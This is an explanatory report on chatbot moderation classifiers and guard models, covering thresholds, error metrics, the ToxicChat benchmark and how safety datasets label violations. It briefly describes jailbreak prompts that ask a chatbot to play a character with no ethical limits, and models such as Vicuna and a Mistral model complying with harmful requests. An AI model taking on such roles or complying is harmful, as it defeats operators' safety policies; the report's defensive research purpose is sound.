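# Detecting toxicity and policy violations in conversations between users and chatbots

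## What does a moderation classifier do in a chatbot?

Companies that run chatbots write a policy, which is a set of rules about what users may ask for and what the chatbot may write back. People can't check millions of conversations by hand, so a second model, called a moderation classifier, does most of the checking. It reads a message or a conversation and judges whether the text breaks the policy. Some moderation classifiers are small, specialized models. Others are language models that developers have adapted to the job, and these are called guard models when they run alongside a chatbot. Because the classifier is separate from the chatbot, its operator can update or replace it without retraining the chatbot.

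### One exchange, step by step

Amazon Bedrock is a cloud service that rents out language models. *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes how the service checks conversations with a chatbot that a company has built on it. The service checks each user message against all the rules the company has switched on, in parallel to save time. If the message breaks a rule, the user sees a notice the company wrote in advance instead of an answer from the language model. If the message passes, the service also checks the chatbot's reply. If the reply breaks a rule, the service either replaces it with another prewritten notice or masks the personal details in it. Otherwise, the user gets the reply unchanged.

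Prompt classification means judging the user's message, and response classification means judging the chatbot's reply, usually with the user's message as context. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a paper on Meta's first guard model, treats these as separate tasks and illustrates why with an example. A user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from the zoo. The question is harmless, but the reply advises a crime, and a single verdict on the whole exchange would not show which party broke the rules.

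Besides blocking a request, a service can allow, log, route or escalate it, according to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a recent guard model. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect" mode in which the filter only records what it finds, so that a company can see how the filter behaves before turning on blocking.

OpenAI lets the developer decide what to do with moderation scores. Since June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, a developer can request scores for the user's message and the model's reply in the same call that produces the reply. The model replies as usual regardless of the scores. OpenAI's guide to the service, *Moderation*, recommends the yes-or-no flag for a first pass and the finer scores for logs, audit trails and human review queues. It advises against blocking content automatically based on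 a score. A refusal can also trigger the classifier, because a chatbot that declines to explain how to build a weapon may still discuss the weapon.

Many chatbots display their replies while still generating them, which makes the replies harder to check in time. OpenAI's scores arrive only after the whole reply has been generated, so a developer who wants to check it before the user sees it has to hold the text back. Microsoft can release a streamed reply in segments as each one is finished, and warns developers to plan for replies that filtering leaves incomplete.

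Some verdicts affect more than a single message. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would warn people who try to find child sexual abuse material. The company will also remove the flagged conversation and pause the user's access for 24 hours, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Repeated violations may lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities.

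### Toxicity and policy violations

According to Inan and colleagues, a developer needs a taxonomy and a set of guidelines before building a classifier. The taxonomy lists the categories of forbidden content, and the guidelines define what is allowed and what is forbidden within each category. Companies don't share a standard taxonomy. The 2023 Llama Guard taxonomy had six categories, including sexual content, illegal weapons and criminal planning, while OpenAI's current one has thirteen.

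Toxicity overlaps with policy violation but is not the same thing. It means offensive, hateful, harassing or otherwise abusive content, though each dataset defines it differently. The most influential definition came from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary whose Perspective API scored online comments. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) gives that definition as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" comment that will probably make people leave the discussion.

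Take two invented messages to a chatbot:

- "You useless heap of scrap, my toaster gives better answers than you do."
- "Good evening, and thank you for your help so far. Could you please explain how to get the security tag off a jacket so that the shop's alarm stays silent?"

The insult is toxic by almost any definition. The request asks for help with theft, which OpenAI's "illicit" category covers, with "how to shoplift" as its example. But the request is polite, so a classifier that looks for rudeness would miss it.

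Policies differ on whether the insult is a violation. OpenAI's present harassment category covers harassing language "towards any target", which could include a chatbot. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's account of how it built its moderation system, gives an earlier, narrower definition based on the effect on "individuals in real life", which would exclude a chatbot. Llama Guard's six categories don't cover an insult unless it contains a slur or attacks people for something like their race or religion. So two companies' classifiers can label the same message differently and both be correct under their own company's rules.

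The topic of a message also does not determine whether it violates the policy. *HaloGuard 1.0* places the hardest cases near the policy's boundary, where words about weapons, fraud or self-harm appear in journalism, legal analysis, historical research and support for victims. Markov and colleagues' taxonomy counts "I will kill you" as violence, though the same words may be acceptable in fiction.

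### From score to decision

Most classifiers produce a score, which the service must turn into a decision. The classifier flags an item when its score is above a set threshold. In an example from OpenAI's guide, the model scores a frame from a war film 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags it only for violence. A homework helper for children could set its own threshold for graphic violence at 0.3 and reject the frame for both violence and graphic violence.

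Microsoft grades content by severity instead and lets customers set the minimum severity to flag at low, medium or high. The "low" setting flags the most content, although Microsoft's overview wrongly labels it "least restrictive". For text models in its catalog, Microsoft filters content of medium severity and above by default.

A threshold suits only the model version it was chosen for. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and warns developers that rules based on its scores may need recalibrating. Hartmann and colleagues describe how researchers used a later version of Perspective API to rescore the same texts in RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of prompts for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number counted as toxic by 49 percent.

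### Counting the errors

Researchers score a classifier by comparing its results with gold labels, which are the labels they treat as correct. These usually come from human annotators who have read the item and the policy. Each result is one of four types. A true positive is a violation that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a violation that it misses. A false positive is an acceptable message that it flags, and a true negative is an acceptable message that it does not flag.

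The counts in this table are invented. They describe 1,000 messages, of which 50 are violations.

| Gold label | Classifier flags it | Classifier lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 40 (true positives, TP) | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 50 |
| Acceptable | 20 (false positives, FP) | 930 (true negatives, TN) | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Four measures follow from it:

- Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations: TP / (TP + FP) = 40 / 60, or 0.67.
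- Recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 40 / 50, or 0.80.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here comes to 0.73.
- The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable items that the classifier wrongly flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 20 / 950, or about 2 percent.

Precision and the false-positive rate both concern wrongful flags, and people often confuse them. Here the classifier flags only 2 percent of acceptable messages, yet a third of all its flags are wrong, because acceptable messages far outnumber the 40 real violations.

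F1 uses the harmonic mean of precision and recall because their ordinary average can look respectable even when one of them is very low. A classifier that flagged all 1,000 messages would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.05. The ordinary average would be 0.53, but F1 would be below 0.10.

Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the gold label, is even less useful. The classifier in the table is right 97 percent of the time, but one that never flagged anything would be right 95 percent of the time. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they audited their annotators. Violations were so rare that annotators and auditors could agree on almost every item and still disagree about the violations, so the team scored annotators by F1 on a selected sample instead. Real violations can be far rarer than the table's 5 percent. In a sample of OpenAI's user prompts, 0.04 percent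 involved self-harm.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the true positives from 40 to 30 and the false positives from 20 to 5. Precision rises to 0.86 and recall falls to 0.60. F1 falls only from 0.73 to 0.71, although the classifier now misses ten more violations and flags fifteen fewer acceptable messages. Which threshold is better depends on how harmful misses and false alarms are to the service, which F1 doesn't measure.

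A better classifier can improve precision or recall without lowering the other. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a new image classifier for child sexual abuse material. The company estimated that it would flag 48 percent fewer images than the existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America. That would nearly double precision and keep recall about the same.

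All of these figures depend on the gold labels being correct. If an annotator marks a violation as acceptable by mistake, a correct flag from the classifier counts as a false positive.

### From comment filters to guard models

Automated moderation of this kind developed around comment sections. Jigsaw launched Perspective API in 2017, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Its users included the New York Times. OpenAI then trained a classifier on samples of its own traffic and opened it to developers as the moderation endpoint, which Markov and colleagues describe. In December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a language model that takes the policy as part of its input and writes "safe" or "unsafe", and similar guard models followed. As of December 2026, Perspective API is in its last month. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition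 Period* sets the end of service at December 31 and offers no help with migration. OpenAI's endpoint still runs, now on a model built on GPT-4o that OpenAI announced in September 2024 in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. OpenAI shut down the older text-only versions in October 2025, according to its *Deprecations*, and its November 2026 list of coming shutdowns does not include the current model. Microsoft still sells its content filter, now under the name Foundry Safety. Developers also keep releasing new guard models, including *HaloGuard 1.0* in July 2026.

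### Why a chat is not a comment thread

The first tools for moderating chatbot conversations came from comment moderation, and they are poorly suited to the task. Comment filters look for views expressed abusively, but chatbot users ask for things or give instructions, and the danger often lies in what a helpful answer would let them do. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity refers to readers leaving a discussion, which has no obvious meaning in a private exchange between one person and a chatbot.

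A policy may well also require different things of the user and the chatbot. Inan and colleagues found in 2023 that none of the available moderation tools, including Perspective API and OpenAI's endpoint, distinguished between risks from the user and risks from the chatbot. Llama Guard's guidelines require the chatbot to provide links to appropriate health resources when a user expresses an intent to self-harm. Even an entirely supportive reply violates the guidelines if it lacks those links, and recognizing the violation requires reading the user's message as well as the reply.

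Markov and colleagues report that the examples in OpenAI's traffic were usually much longer than those in public research datasets, which often came from Wikipedia or Twitter. The traffic also contained few-shot prompts, in which the user supplies several worked examples before the request. Models that the team trained on the public datasets did poorly on this traffic. Outsiders could later test for the same weakness with ToxicChat, a public collection of real exchanges between users and a chatbot. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective API scored only the first 501 characters of any text, fewer than a hundred words of English, so instructions for making a poison that appeared after that point in a chatbot's reply could not have affected the score.

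## Why do classifiers trained on social media miss toxic chatbot messages?

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a public benchmark of about 10,000 messages that people sent to a chatbot, with the toxic ones marked. Among the existing moderation classifiers the team tested, OpenAI's endpoint caught 11.7 percent of the toxic messages and Perspective API caught 2.7 percent. The team argued that classifiers miss these messages because people write differently to chatbots than they do on social media, and other researchers still repeat this explanation. *Opir* (2026), a paper on a newer safety classifier, describes a shift from forum-style toxicity to role-play and instructions. Later measurements suggest that differences in writing are only part of the reason, and that thresholds and definitions of toxicity explain much of the poor performance.

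### How the team built the dataset

The messages came from the online demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot based on Meta's LLaMA model. Lin and colleagues drew a random sample from March 30 to April 12, 2023, and kept only the first exchange of each conversation. They dropped messages that were not in English or had fewer than three words, and masked personal details. Dropping the shortest messages probably removed some of the bluntest insults, which a comment filter would have been most likely to catch.

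Four of the researchers labeled the messages as toxic or non-toxic. They took their definitions from a 2019 competition on offensive language in social media, but also counted "some other undesired content" as toxic. In a trial, all four labeled the same 720 messages, and a message counted as toxic if at least three of them agreed. They reached 96 percent agreement and found 7.22 percent of the messages toxic.

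During this first round, the team noticed jailbreak prompts, which are messages written to make a chatbot ignore its rules. In these prompts, users often ask the chatbot to play a character with no ethical limits, and much of the text can look harmless. The team treated jailbreak prompts as a special kind of toxic message and gave them an extra label.

More than nine in ten messages were harmless, so the researchers looked for a way to avoid reading them all. When they tried Perspective on the trial messages, no threshold cleanly separated toxic from non-toxic messages, but those with very low scores were almost always non-toxic. The team therefore accepted any message that scored below about 0.037 as non-toxic without reading it. This filter accepted 4,668 of the first 7,599 messages and left 2,931 for people to label. The team then labeled another 2,756 messages by hand to enlarge the test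 set.

Two annotators read each remaining message, and the team discussed every conflict until it reached agreement. As a last check, the researchers used GPT-4 to search the messages marked non-toxic for toxic ones the annotators had missed, so this step could add toxic labels but not remove any. After removing unsuitable items, the team released 10,166 messages, of which 7.10 percent were toxic and 1.75 percent were jailbreak prompts.

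### What the filter can hide

People labeled 5,634 of the released messages, according to a blog post by Lin and colleagues. The other 4,500 or so count as non-toxic only because Perspective gave them a low score. On the trial messages, the filter would have missed one of 48 toxic messages, which the team considered acceptable. But with only 48 toxic messages in the sample, the true miss rate could be as high as 11 percent. Among the first 7,599 messages, the filter would have missed about a dozen toxic ones at the trial's rate and about sixty at the upper limit.

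Even sixty errors would be few compared with the roughly 720 toxic messages in the ToxicChat release, but the errors are unlikely to be random. A comment filter gives its lowest scores to polite text, so the toxic messages it misses will tend to be polite requests for something harmful, which the team built the dataset partly to expose. A classifier trained on ToxicChat would learn to treat these requests as acceptable.

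Lin and colleagues report that they scored the classifiers only on messages that people had labeled. This keeps the filter's mistakes from counting as gold labels in the test, but it also favors Perspective, because the test leaves out the toxic messages that Perspective scored lowest in the first batch. Toxic messages are also more common in the human-labeled part, at about 13 percent compared with 7 percent of the whole release, and a classifier's precision usually looks better when violations are more common.

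### The 2023 baselines

The team split the release at random into a training half and a test half. They used the yes-or-no flag from OpenAI's endpoint and set a threshold of 0.7 for Perspective, as its website recommended. They also tested two open classifiers: HateBERT, trained on more than a million posts from communities banned from Reddit, and ToxDectRoberta, trained on tweets. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column gives the share of jailbreak prompts that each classifier flagged as toxic.

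| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jailbreak recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9 | 22.4 | 34.6 | 8.1 |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 84.3 | 11.7 | 20.6 | 10.5 |
| HateBERT | 6.3 | 77.3 | 11.6 | 60.5 |
| Perspective API | 90.9 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 1.2 |

These percentages imply that the test half contained about 366 toxic messages. Perspective flagged only 11 messages, 10 of them correctly. OpenAI's endpoint flagged 51 and was right about 43. Both services were usually right when they flagged a message, but they missed most of the toxic ones.

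Perspective caught one of about 86 jailbreak prompts. Part of the reason may be its 501-character limit, since the revealing part of a long role-play prompt can easily come after that point.

HateBERT had the opposite problem. It caught most toxic messages by flagging nearly everything, and its precision of 6.3 percent was lower than if it had flagged every message in the test half. This figure also casts doubt on how the team ran the test. On the human-labeled messages alone, a classifier with HateBERT's recall would have a precision of about 10 percent even if it flagged every acceptable message. A precision of 6.3 percent is possible only on a wider set, so the team probably tested at least HateBERT on the whole test half.

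### Training on older datasets

Ready-made classifiers differ in design as well as in training data, so Lin and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small general-purpose language model, on one dataset at a time and tested each version on ToxicChat. They shrank the larger datasets and ran each experiment five times with different random seeds. The table gives the averages.

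| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jailbreak recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hate speech on Twitter | 22.6 | 15.9 | 18.6 | 7.9 |
| Jigsaw comments | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 | 4.7 |
| ToxiGen, text generated by GPT-3 | 20.4 | 61.3 | 30.5 | 80.0 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 36.9 | 67.5 | 47.7 | 37.7 |
| ConvAbuse | 59.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 | 32.3 |
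| The six sets above combined | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 | 5.1 |
| ToxicChat | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 83.5 |

Training on ToxicChat produced the best F1 score, by 20 points. Some of that lead exists because the training and test messages came from the same two weeks of the same demo, and the same four people labeled them. A model trained on one half can learn the annotators' habits as well as the language of chatbot users.

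Training on the combined set worked less well than training on ConvAbuse or RealToxicityPrompts alone, which suggests that a classifier needs more than additional examples of toxicity. The labels mean different things across the six sets, and the film reviews have little to do with toxicity.

ConvAbuse, the best of the older sets, also consists of messages to chatbots. In *ConvAbuse*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021) studied how people abused a social bot for Amazon's Alexa, a Facebook Messenger bot that tried to sell carbon offsets to air travelers, and a version of ELIZA, the 1960s program that imitates a psychotherapist. Eight gender studies students rated 6,837 user messages on a scale from non-abusive to strongly abusive, with at least three ratings for each message.

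Users aimed 92 percent of the abuse at the bot. Sexual harassment was the most common type, at about 40 percent, followed by sexism at 19 percent and attacks on the bot's intelligence at 12 percent. The dataset records what users wrote to chatbots, but Lin and colleagues' appendix wrongly describes it as toxic chatbot output.

ConvAbuse and ToxicChat both contain messages from users to chatbots, but the users wanted different things. ConvAbuse's users insulted or propositioned bots that could do little for them, while ToxicChat's users could ask Vicuna for an essay or a story and get one. That may be why a classifier trained on ConvAbuse did better on ToxicChat than one trained on Jigsaw's comments, but still far worse than one trained on ToxicChat itself. Its narrow lead over the classifier trained on RealToxicityPrompts means little, because its F1 had a standard deviation of 8 points across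 the five runs.

### Adding the chatbot's reply

Lin and colleagues expected a classifier to do better if it could also read Vicuna's reply. A refusal would be a strong hint that the user had asked for something forbidden, and a toxic reply might be easier to recognize than the message that led to it. They trained RoBERTa on the user's message alone, the reply alone, and both together.

| What the classifier reads | F1 | Jailbreak recall |
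|---|---|---|
| User's message | 72.1 | 83.5 |
| Chatbot's reply | 63.3 | 54.4 |
| Both | 72.6 | 82.8 |

Adding the reply raised F1 by half a point, well within the variation between runs. It did not help with jailbreak prompts either, contrary to the claim in the paper's introduction.

A classifier that saw only Vicuna's replies beat every classifier that was trained on older datasets and read the users' messages, so the replies do carry information. But the user's message apparently already contains most of that information, and the gold label concerns only that message. Jailbreak prompts pose a further difficulty because the dataset includes only the first exchange. In the examples that Lin and colleagues print, Vicuna mostly accepts the role and offers to help in that exchange, and anything harmful would come later.

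Cercas Curry and colleagues found much the same in 2021. BERT, a language model similar to RoBERTa, scored 88.9 on ConvAbuse when it read the user's message alone, 89.0 when it also read the bot's preceding turn, and 88.2 with one more turn from each side. Simpler classifiers got worse as the team added context. Both experiments tested prompt classification, so they do not show that a classifier can judge a chatbot's reply without the user's message.

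### How much of the gap comes from the thresholds?

Perspective's recall of 2.7 percent was measured at a threshold of 0.7, so it doesn't show whether Perspective gave toxic messages higher scores than harmless ones. Inan and colleagues tested that later in 2023 with AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds. AUPRC runs from 0 to 1, and random scoring would get roughly the base rate, here between 0.07 and 0.13. On ToxicChat, OpenAI's endpoint got 0.588 and Perspective 0.532. Both ranked toxic messages well above harmless ones, and Perspective was close behind OpenAI even though its recall in the original test was less than a quarter as high.

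Lin and colleagues relied on this when they used Perspective as a filter. Perspective had missed 97 percent of toxic messages at one threshold, but at a threshold of 0.037 it would have caught 47 of the 48 toxic messages in the trial. However, about five in six of the messages above 0.037 were harmless, and the team had chosen that threshold using the same messages.

There was no particular reason to expect Perspective's recommended threshold of 0.7 to suit a chatbot. Hartmann and colleagues explain that Jigsaw normalized Perspective's scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike any real traffic, and that the published guidance on thresholds applied to particular collections and tasks. They also note that researchers had used Perspective's scores to label RealToxicityPrompts. RoBERTa, trained on that dataset, found 67.5 percent of the toxic messages in ToxicChat, so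 Perspective's scores probably contained more information about toxic prompts than its flags at 0.7 showed.

The clearest evidence is for OpenAI's endpoint. The *ToxicChat-T5-Large Model Card*, which the dataset's developers at LMSYS published with a new classifier in early 2024, includes results for the endpoint at a threshold of 0.02. Recall was 69.9 percent, precision was 54.8 percent, and F1 was 61.4, about three times the original 20.6.

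OpenAI had also updated its model in the meantime, and LMSYS used a newer version of the test set. But the endpoint's AUPRC was 0.631, only slightly above what Inan and colleagues had measured, so most of the improvement in F1 probably came from the change in threshold. LMSYS does not explain how it chose 0.02. If it picked the value that worked best on the test messages, the F1 score overstates how well the endpoint would do on new messages.

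The new classifier, which LMSYS had trained on ToxicChat, reached an F1 of 82.2. The lower threshold and the updates together closed about two thirds of the original F1 gap between the endpoint and this classifier. However, the new classifier's AUPRC was 0.885, compared with 0.631 for the endpoint, and no choice of threshold can close that gap.

### Definition or language?

Markov and colleagues wrote that classifiers trained on public data would not work well on OpenAI's traffic because both the data and the taxonomies differ. Classifiers tested on ToxicChat face both problems. One example its developers give is a polite request to rank races by IQ. The request is racist, but its politeness makes it a poor fit for Jigsaw's definition of toxicity in Perspective, so a low score could be correct under that definition.

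Inan and colleagues' results by category show how much definitions can matter when the language stays the same. They tested OpenAI's endpoint and Perspective on prompts written to a chatbot. For violence and hate, which both services cover in some form, OpenAI's endpoint had an AUPRC of 0.666 and Perspective 0.578. For weapons, which neither taxonomy included, the scores were 0.035 and 0.054, and for drugs 0.085 and 0.110. Weapons and drugs were also rarer in the data, which lowers AUPRC, but both services were still close to guessing, since random scores would have given about 0.02 for weapons and 0.07 for drugs.

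Classifiers also seem to do poorly in the reverse case, when the text is from social media but the definition of what they should detect changes. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human labels for political incivility. No score threshold gave an F1 above 33.

Jailbreak prompts, the most obvious addition to ToxicChat's definition of toxicity, do not explain the low recall. If all of them are labeled toxic, as Lin and colleagues' description implies, they make up nearly a quarter of the toxic test messages, and leaving them out would raise recall only to about 12 percent for OpenAI's endpoint and 3 percent for Perspective. Lin and colleagues do not categorize the other toxic messages, so it is unclear how many are insults and how many are requests that a comment filter was not designed to catch.

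Even guard models, which are built for chatbots, can score poorly on ToxicChat. In a comparison in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), four recent guard models had F1 scores between 51 and 61 on the dataset, lower than the small RoBERTa model that Lin and colleagues trained on it in 2023. Unfamiliarity with chatbot language is unlikely to explain these low scores. A more plausible reason is that the guard models were built around different definitions of toxicity from ToxicChat's, although thresholds and label errors could also contribute.

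To isolate the effect of language, researchers would have to apply the same definition of toxicity to comments and chatbot messages. Cercas Curry and colleagues came closest to doing this. They trained BERT on Wikipedia comments released by Jigsaw, counting those labeled as obscene, threatening, insulting or hateful as abusive, and tested it on ConvAbuse. The comments averaged 65 words or word fragments, while the messages to the bots averaged between five and seven. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for abusive and acceptable messages, so they cannot be compared with the ToxicChat scores.

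| Training data | Macro F1 on ConvAbuse |
|---|---|
| ConvAbuse | 88.9 |
| Wikipedia comments, full set | 88.4 |
| Wikipedia comments, cut to a similar size | 83.7 |
| Tweets | 37.6 |

With training sets of similar size, a classifier trained on comments scored about five points lower than one trained on chatbot messages. Training on the full set of comments, which was about 40 times larger than any of the other training sets, made up nearly all of the difference. Tweets were almost useless as training data. But insults to a bot are evidently similar enough to insults on Wikipedia that a classifier can recognize them after training on enough Wikipedia examples.

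This may not hold for requests, since comment threads contain few of them to learn from. We can't tell from Lin and colleagues' experiment, because it changed the language, the definition and the annotators at the same time. They also cut down the larger datasets, so we don't know whether the full set of Jigsaw comments would have narrowed the gap on ToxicChat as it did on ConvAbuse.

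## How do datasets of chatbot conversations define a violation?

A gold label records whether a text breaks rules chosen by the people who built the dataset. Roblox, an online gaming platform, has a policy with 25 categories, including asking for donations and directing other users off the platform. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) used this policy to build a test set of 2,872 exchanges with a language model. Three policy experts labeled each exchange, and a label counted only if two of them agreed. The set has 67 examples of directing users off the platform and 34 of threats, bullying and harassment. Most other policies would allow an invitation to continue a chat in another app.

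Dataset builders also decide where to get the text and whether to label single messages, exchanges or whole conversations. These decisions can change a label even when the rules stay the same.

### Where the text comes from

Two large collections contain live traffic, meaning conversations that people started for their own reasons. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from the Vicuna demo, also the source of ToxicChat's messages, and from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains chats from people who agreed to have them published in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models.

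Live traffic shows how people phrase their requests, but visitors to a free demo are not typical users. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes LMSYS-Chat-1M as a record of evaluation sessions, in which people probe and compare models, often with adversarial or explicit prompts. A few users can also skew the data. In WildChat, 211 users sent one jailbreak prompt 3,903 times. WildChat has since grown to 4.8 million conversations, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in the later data and used only conversations from before September 2024, to avoid most of the activity that was not real conversation.

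Some violations are also scarce in live traffic. OpenAI's endpoint flagged 54,427 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, 33,968 of them for sexual content and only 863 for self-harm.

Red-teaming produces violations faster because people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Anthropic published a large set of red-teaming dialogues in 2022, and other researchers have reused the prompts since. Inan and colleagues used them in Llama Guard's training data, and *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also uses them. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) draws on related prompts that Anthropic also published, and its successor, *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), combines Anthropic's prompts with three other collections. These datasets may therefore share prompts, so one is not a fully independent test set for a classifier trained on another.

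The researchers kept the prompts but generated new replies, often with models that complied readily. Ji and colleagues used Alpaca-7B, whose replies averaged 61 words, while chatbot replies in WildChat averaged 441 tokens (words or word fragments). For both Aegis datasets, the team used a Mistral model that complied with many harmful requests. Newer chatbots usually refuse such requests, so the team added 5,200 refusals to Aegis 2.0, written by a model told to refuse. Violations are also far more common in red-team data than in live traffic. In BeaverTails, 55 percent of the labels are "unsafe", while OpenAI's endpoint flagged about 5 percent of conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

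Developers can instead have a language model write the prompts, which lets them cover rare violations and create matched pairs that differ in intent. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives the example of "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", a pair that should stop a classifier from treating "make" as a warning sign. Most of WildGuardMix, the dataset released with *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), is synthetic, as is most of the training set behind *HaloGuard 1.0*.

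Synthetic prompts tend to be more grammatical, explicit and uniform than real ones, and a classifier can learn that style instead of the policy. HaloGuard's developers tried to prevent this by basing the style of their prompts on real messages. Synthetic prompts can also be mislabeled, because a developer who asks a model for a harmful prompt may get a harmless one, so the intended label still needs to be checked.

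Two other sets in the table below don't fit neatly into any of these groups. OpenAI's evaluation set consists of samples of publicly available text, although Inan and colleagues and many later researchers use it to test prompt classification. *DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced safety ratings from a deliberately diverse group of people. In the version that *SimBench* (2025) describes, 173 raters from the United States and India judged the last chatbot reply in adversarial conversations and could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". The criteria cover harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, according to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024).

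The last row describes a Microsoft dataset. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built it in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* to study a chatbot's own conduct, such as claiming to have feelings.

| Dataset | Source of the text | Unit with a label | Categories | Who labeled it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI evaluation set (2023) | Public text | Single text | 8 | OpenAI | 1,680 texts |
| Llama Guard data (2023) | Red-team prompts, new replies | Prompt and reply separately | 6 | Meta's red team | 13,997 exchanges |
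| BeaverTails (2023) | Red-team prompts, new replies | Question and answer together | 14 | Over 70 crowdworkers | 99,734 different exchanges, 333,963 labels |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (2023) | Live traffic | Message | OpenAI's | OpenAI's endpoint | 1 million conversations |
| DICES-990 (2023) | Adversarial conversations | Last reply | 5 criteria | 173 raters | 990 conversations |
| Aegis (2024) | Red-team prompts, new replies | Whole dialogue | 13 main, 9 rarer | 12 annotators | 26,541 samples |
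| WildChat (2024) | Live traffic | Message | OpenAI's, plus Detoxify's | Two classifiers | 1,039,785 conversations |
| WildGuardMix (2024) | Mostly synthetic | Prompt and reply separately | 13 | Mostly GPT-4; people for the test set | About 92,000 examples |
| Aegis 2.0 (2025) | Earlier prompt collections, new replies | Whole dialogue, then reply | 12 main, 9 finer | 12 annotators; three language models for replies | 34,248 samples |
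| HaloGuard data (2026) | Mostly synthetic | Prompt | 29 harmful policies, 17 harmless | Mostly language models | 1,259,451 prompts |
| Psychological risk factors (2026) | Replies to synthetic users | Reply | 8 | Language models; one person checked a sample | 47,062 replies |

### Labels from other classifiers

Zheng and colleagues labeled the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M without human annotators, by running every message through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, and published the results. Zhao and colleagues did the same for WildChat and added results from Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier.

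A new classifier trained on these labels learns to copy the older classifiers that produced them. If the endpoint misses a polite request for help with shoplifting, the new classifier learns to treat such requests as acceptable. If researchers then test it on more labels from the endpoint, they will count the same mistake as a correct answer.

The endpoint probably made many such mistakes, since it missed most of the toxic messages in ToxicChat. Zheng and colleagues warn that its recall may be low, and found many potentially harmful conversations it had not flagged.

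In WildChat, Detoxify flagged 8.12 percent of users' messages and OpenAI's endpoint flagged 6.05 percent, but both flagged only 3.73 percent. Zhao and colleagues checked examples that only one of the two had flagged and found that most were toxic. If even half of the messages that only Detoxify flagged were toxic, the endpoint missed more than one toxic message for every three messages it flagged. Counting a message as toxic when either classifier flags it would catch some of the messages the endpoint missed, but it would also include both classifiers' false positives. Sexual content accounts for 88.51 percent of the user messages the endpoint flagged, so a classifier trained on those flags would have few examples of other violations to learn from.

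Other datasets have inherited some of these judgments. Rao and colleagues added 1,888 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat to WildGuardMix's training data, only about 2 percent of the total, and used the endpoint's verdicts as labels. The Aegis 2.0 team then compared language models' verdicts with those of WildGuard, the classifier trained on WildGuardMix, and chose the models that matched it most closely to label replies.

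A classifier can avoid some of the mistakes in its training labels. Zheng and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B on messages that the endpoint had flagged, with explanations written by GPT-4, and tested it on 110 messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M that the endpoint had not flagged. The new classifier had an F1 of 0.65, against 0.36 for a newer version of the endpoint. But the choice of test messages put the endpoint at a disadvantage, and the new classifier had also learned from GPT-4's explanations.

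Automatic labels do help researchers compare chatbots. One classifier labeled the replies of all 25 chatbots in LMSYS-Chat-1M, so *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* could compare them without differences between detectors affecting the results.

### One message or a whole exchange?

Suppose a user asks how to make methamphetamine and the chatbot refuses. In the Llama Guard data, the prompt would be labeled unsafe and the reply safe. WildGuardMix would have the same two labels and a third recording the refusal. BeaverTails would have a single label for the exchange, "safe". The first Aegis dataset would also have a single label, but probably "unsafe", because its annotators judged the dialogue as a whole and the question alone breaks the policy.

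BeaverTails labels an exchange safe if it creates or promotes no risk in any of the 14 categories, a standard Ji and colleagues call risk neutralization. An exchange that begins with a harmful question can therefore still be safe if the chatbot answers well. They argue that blocking every harmful question frustrates users whom the chatbot could have steered toward something better. However, a service can apply this standard only after the chatbot has replied, and the label doesn't show whether the question itself broke a rule.

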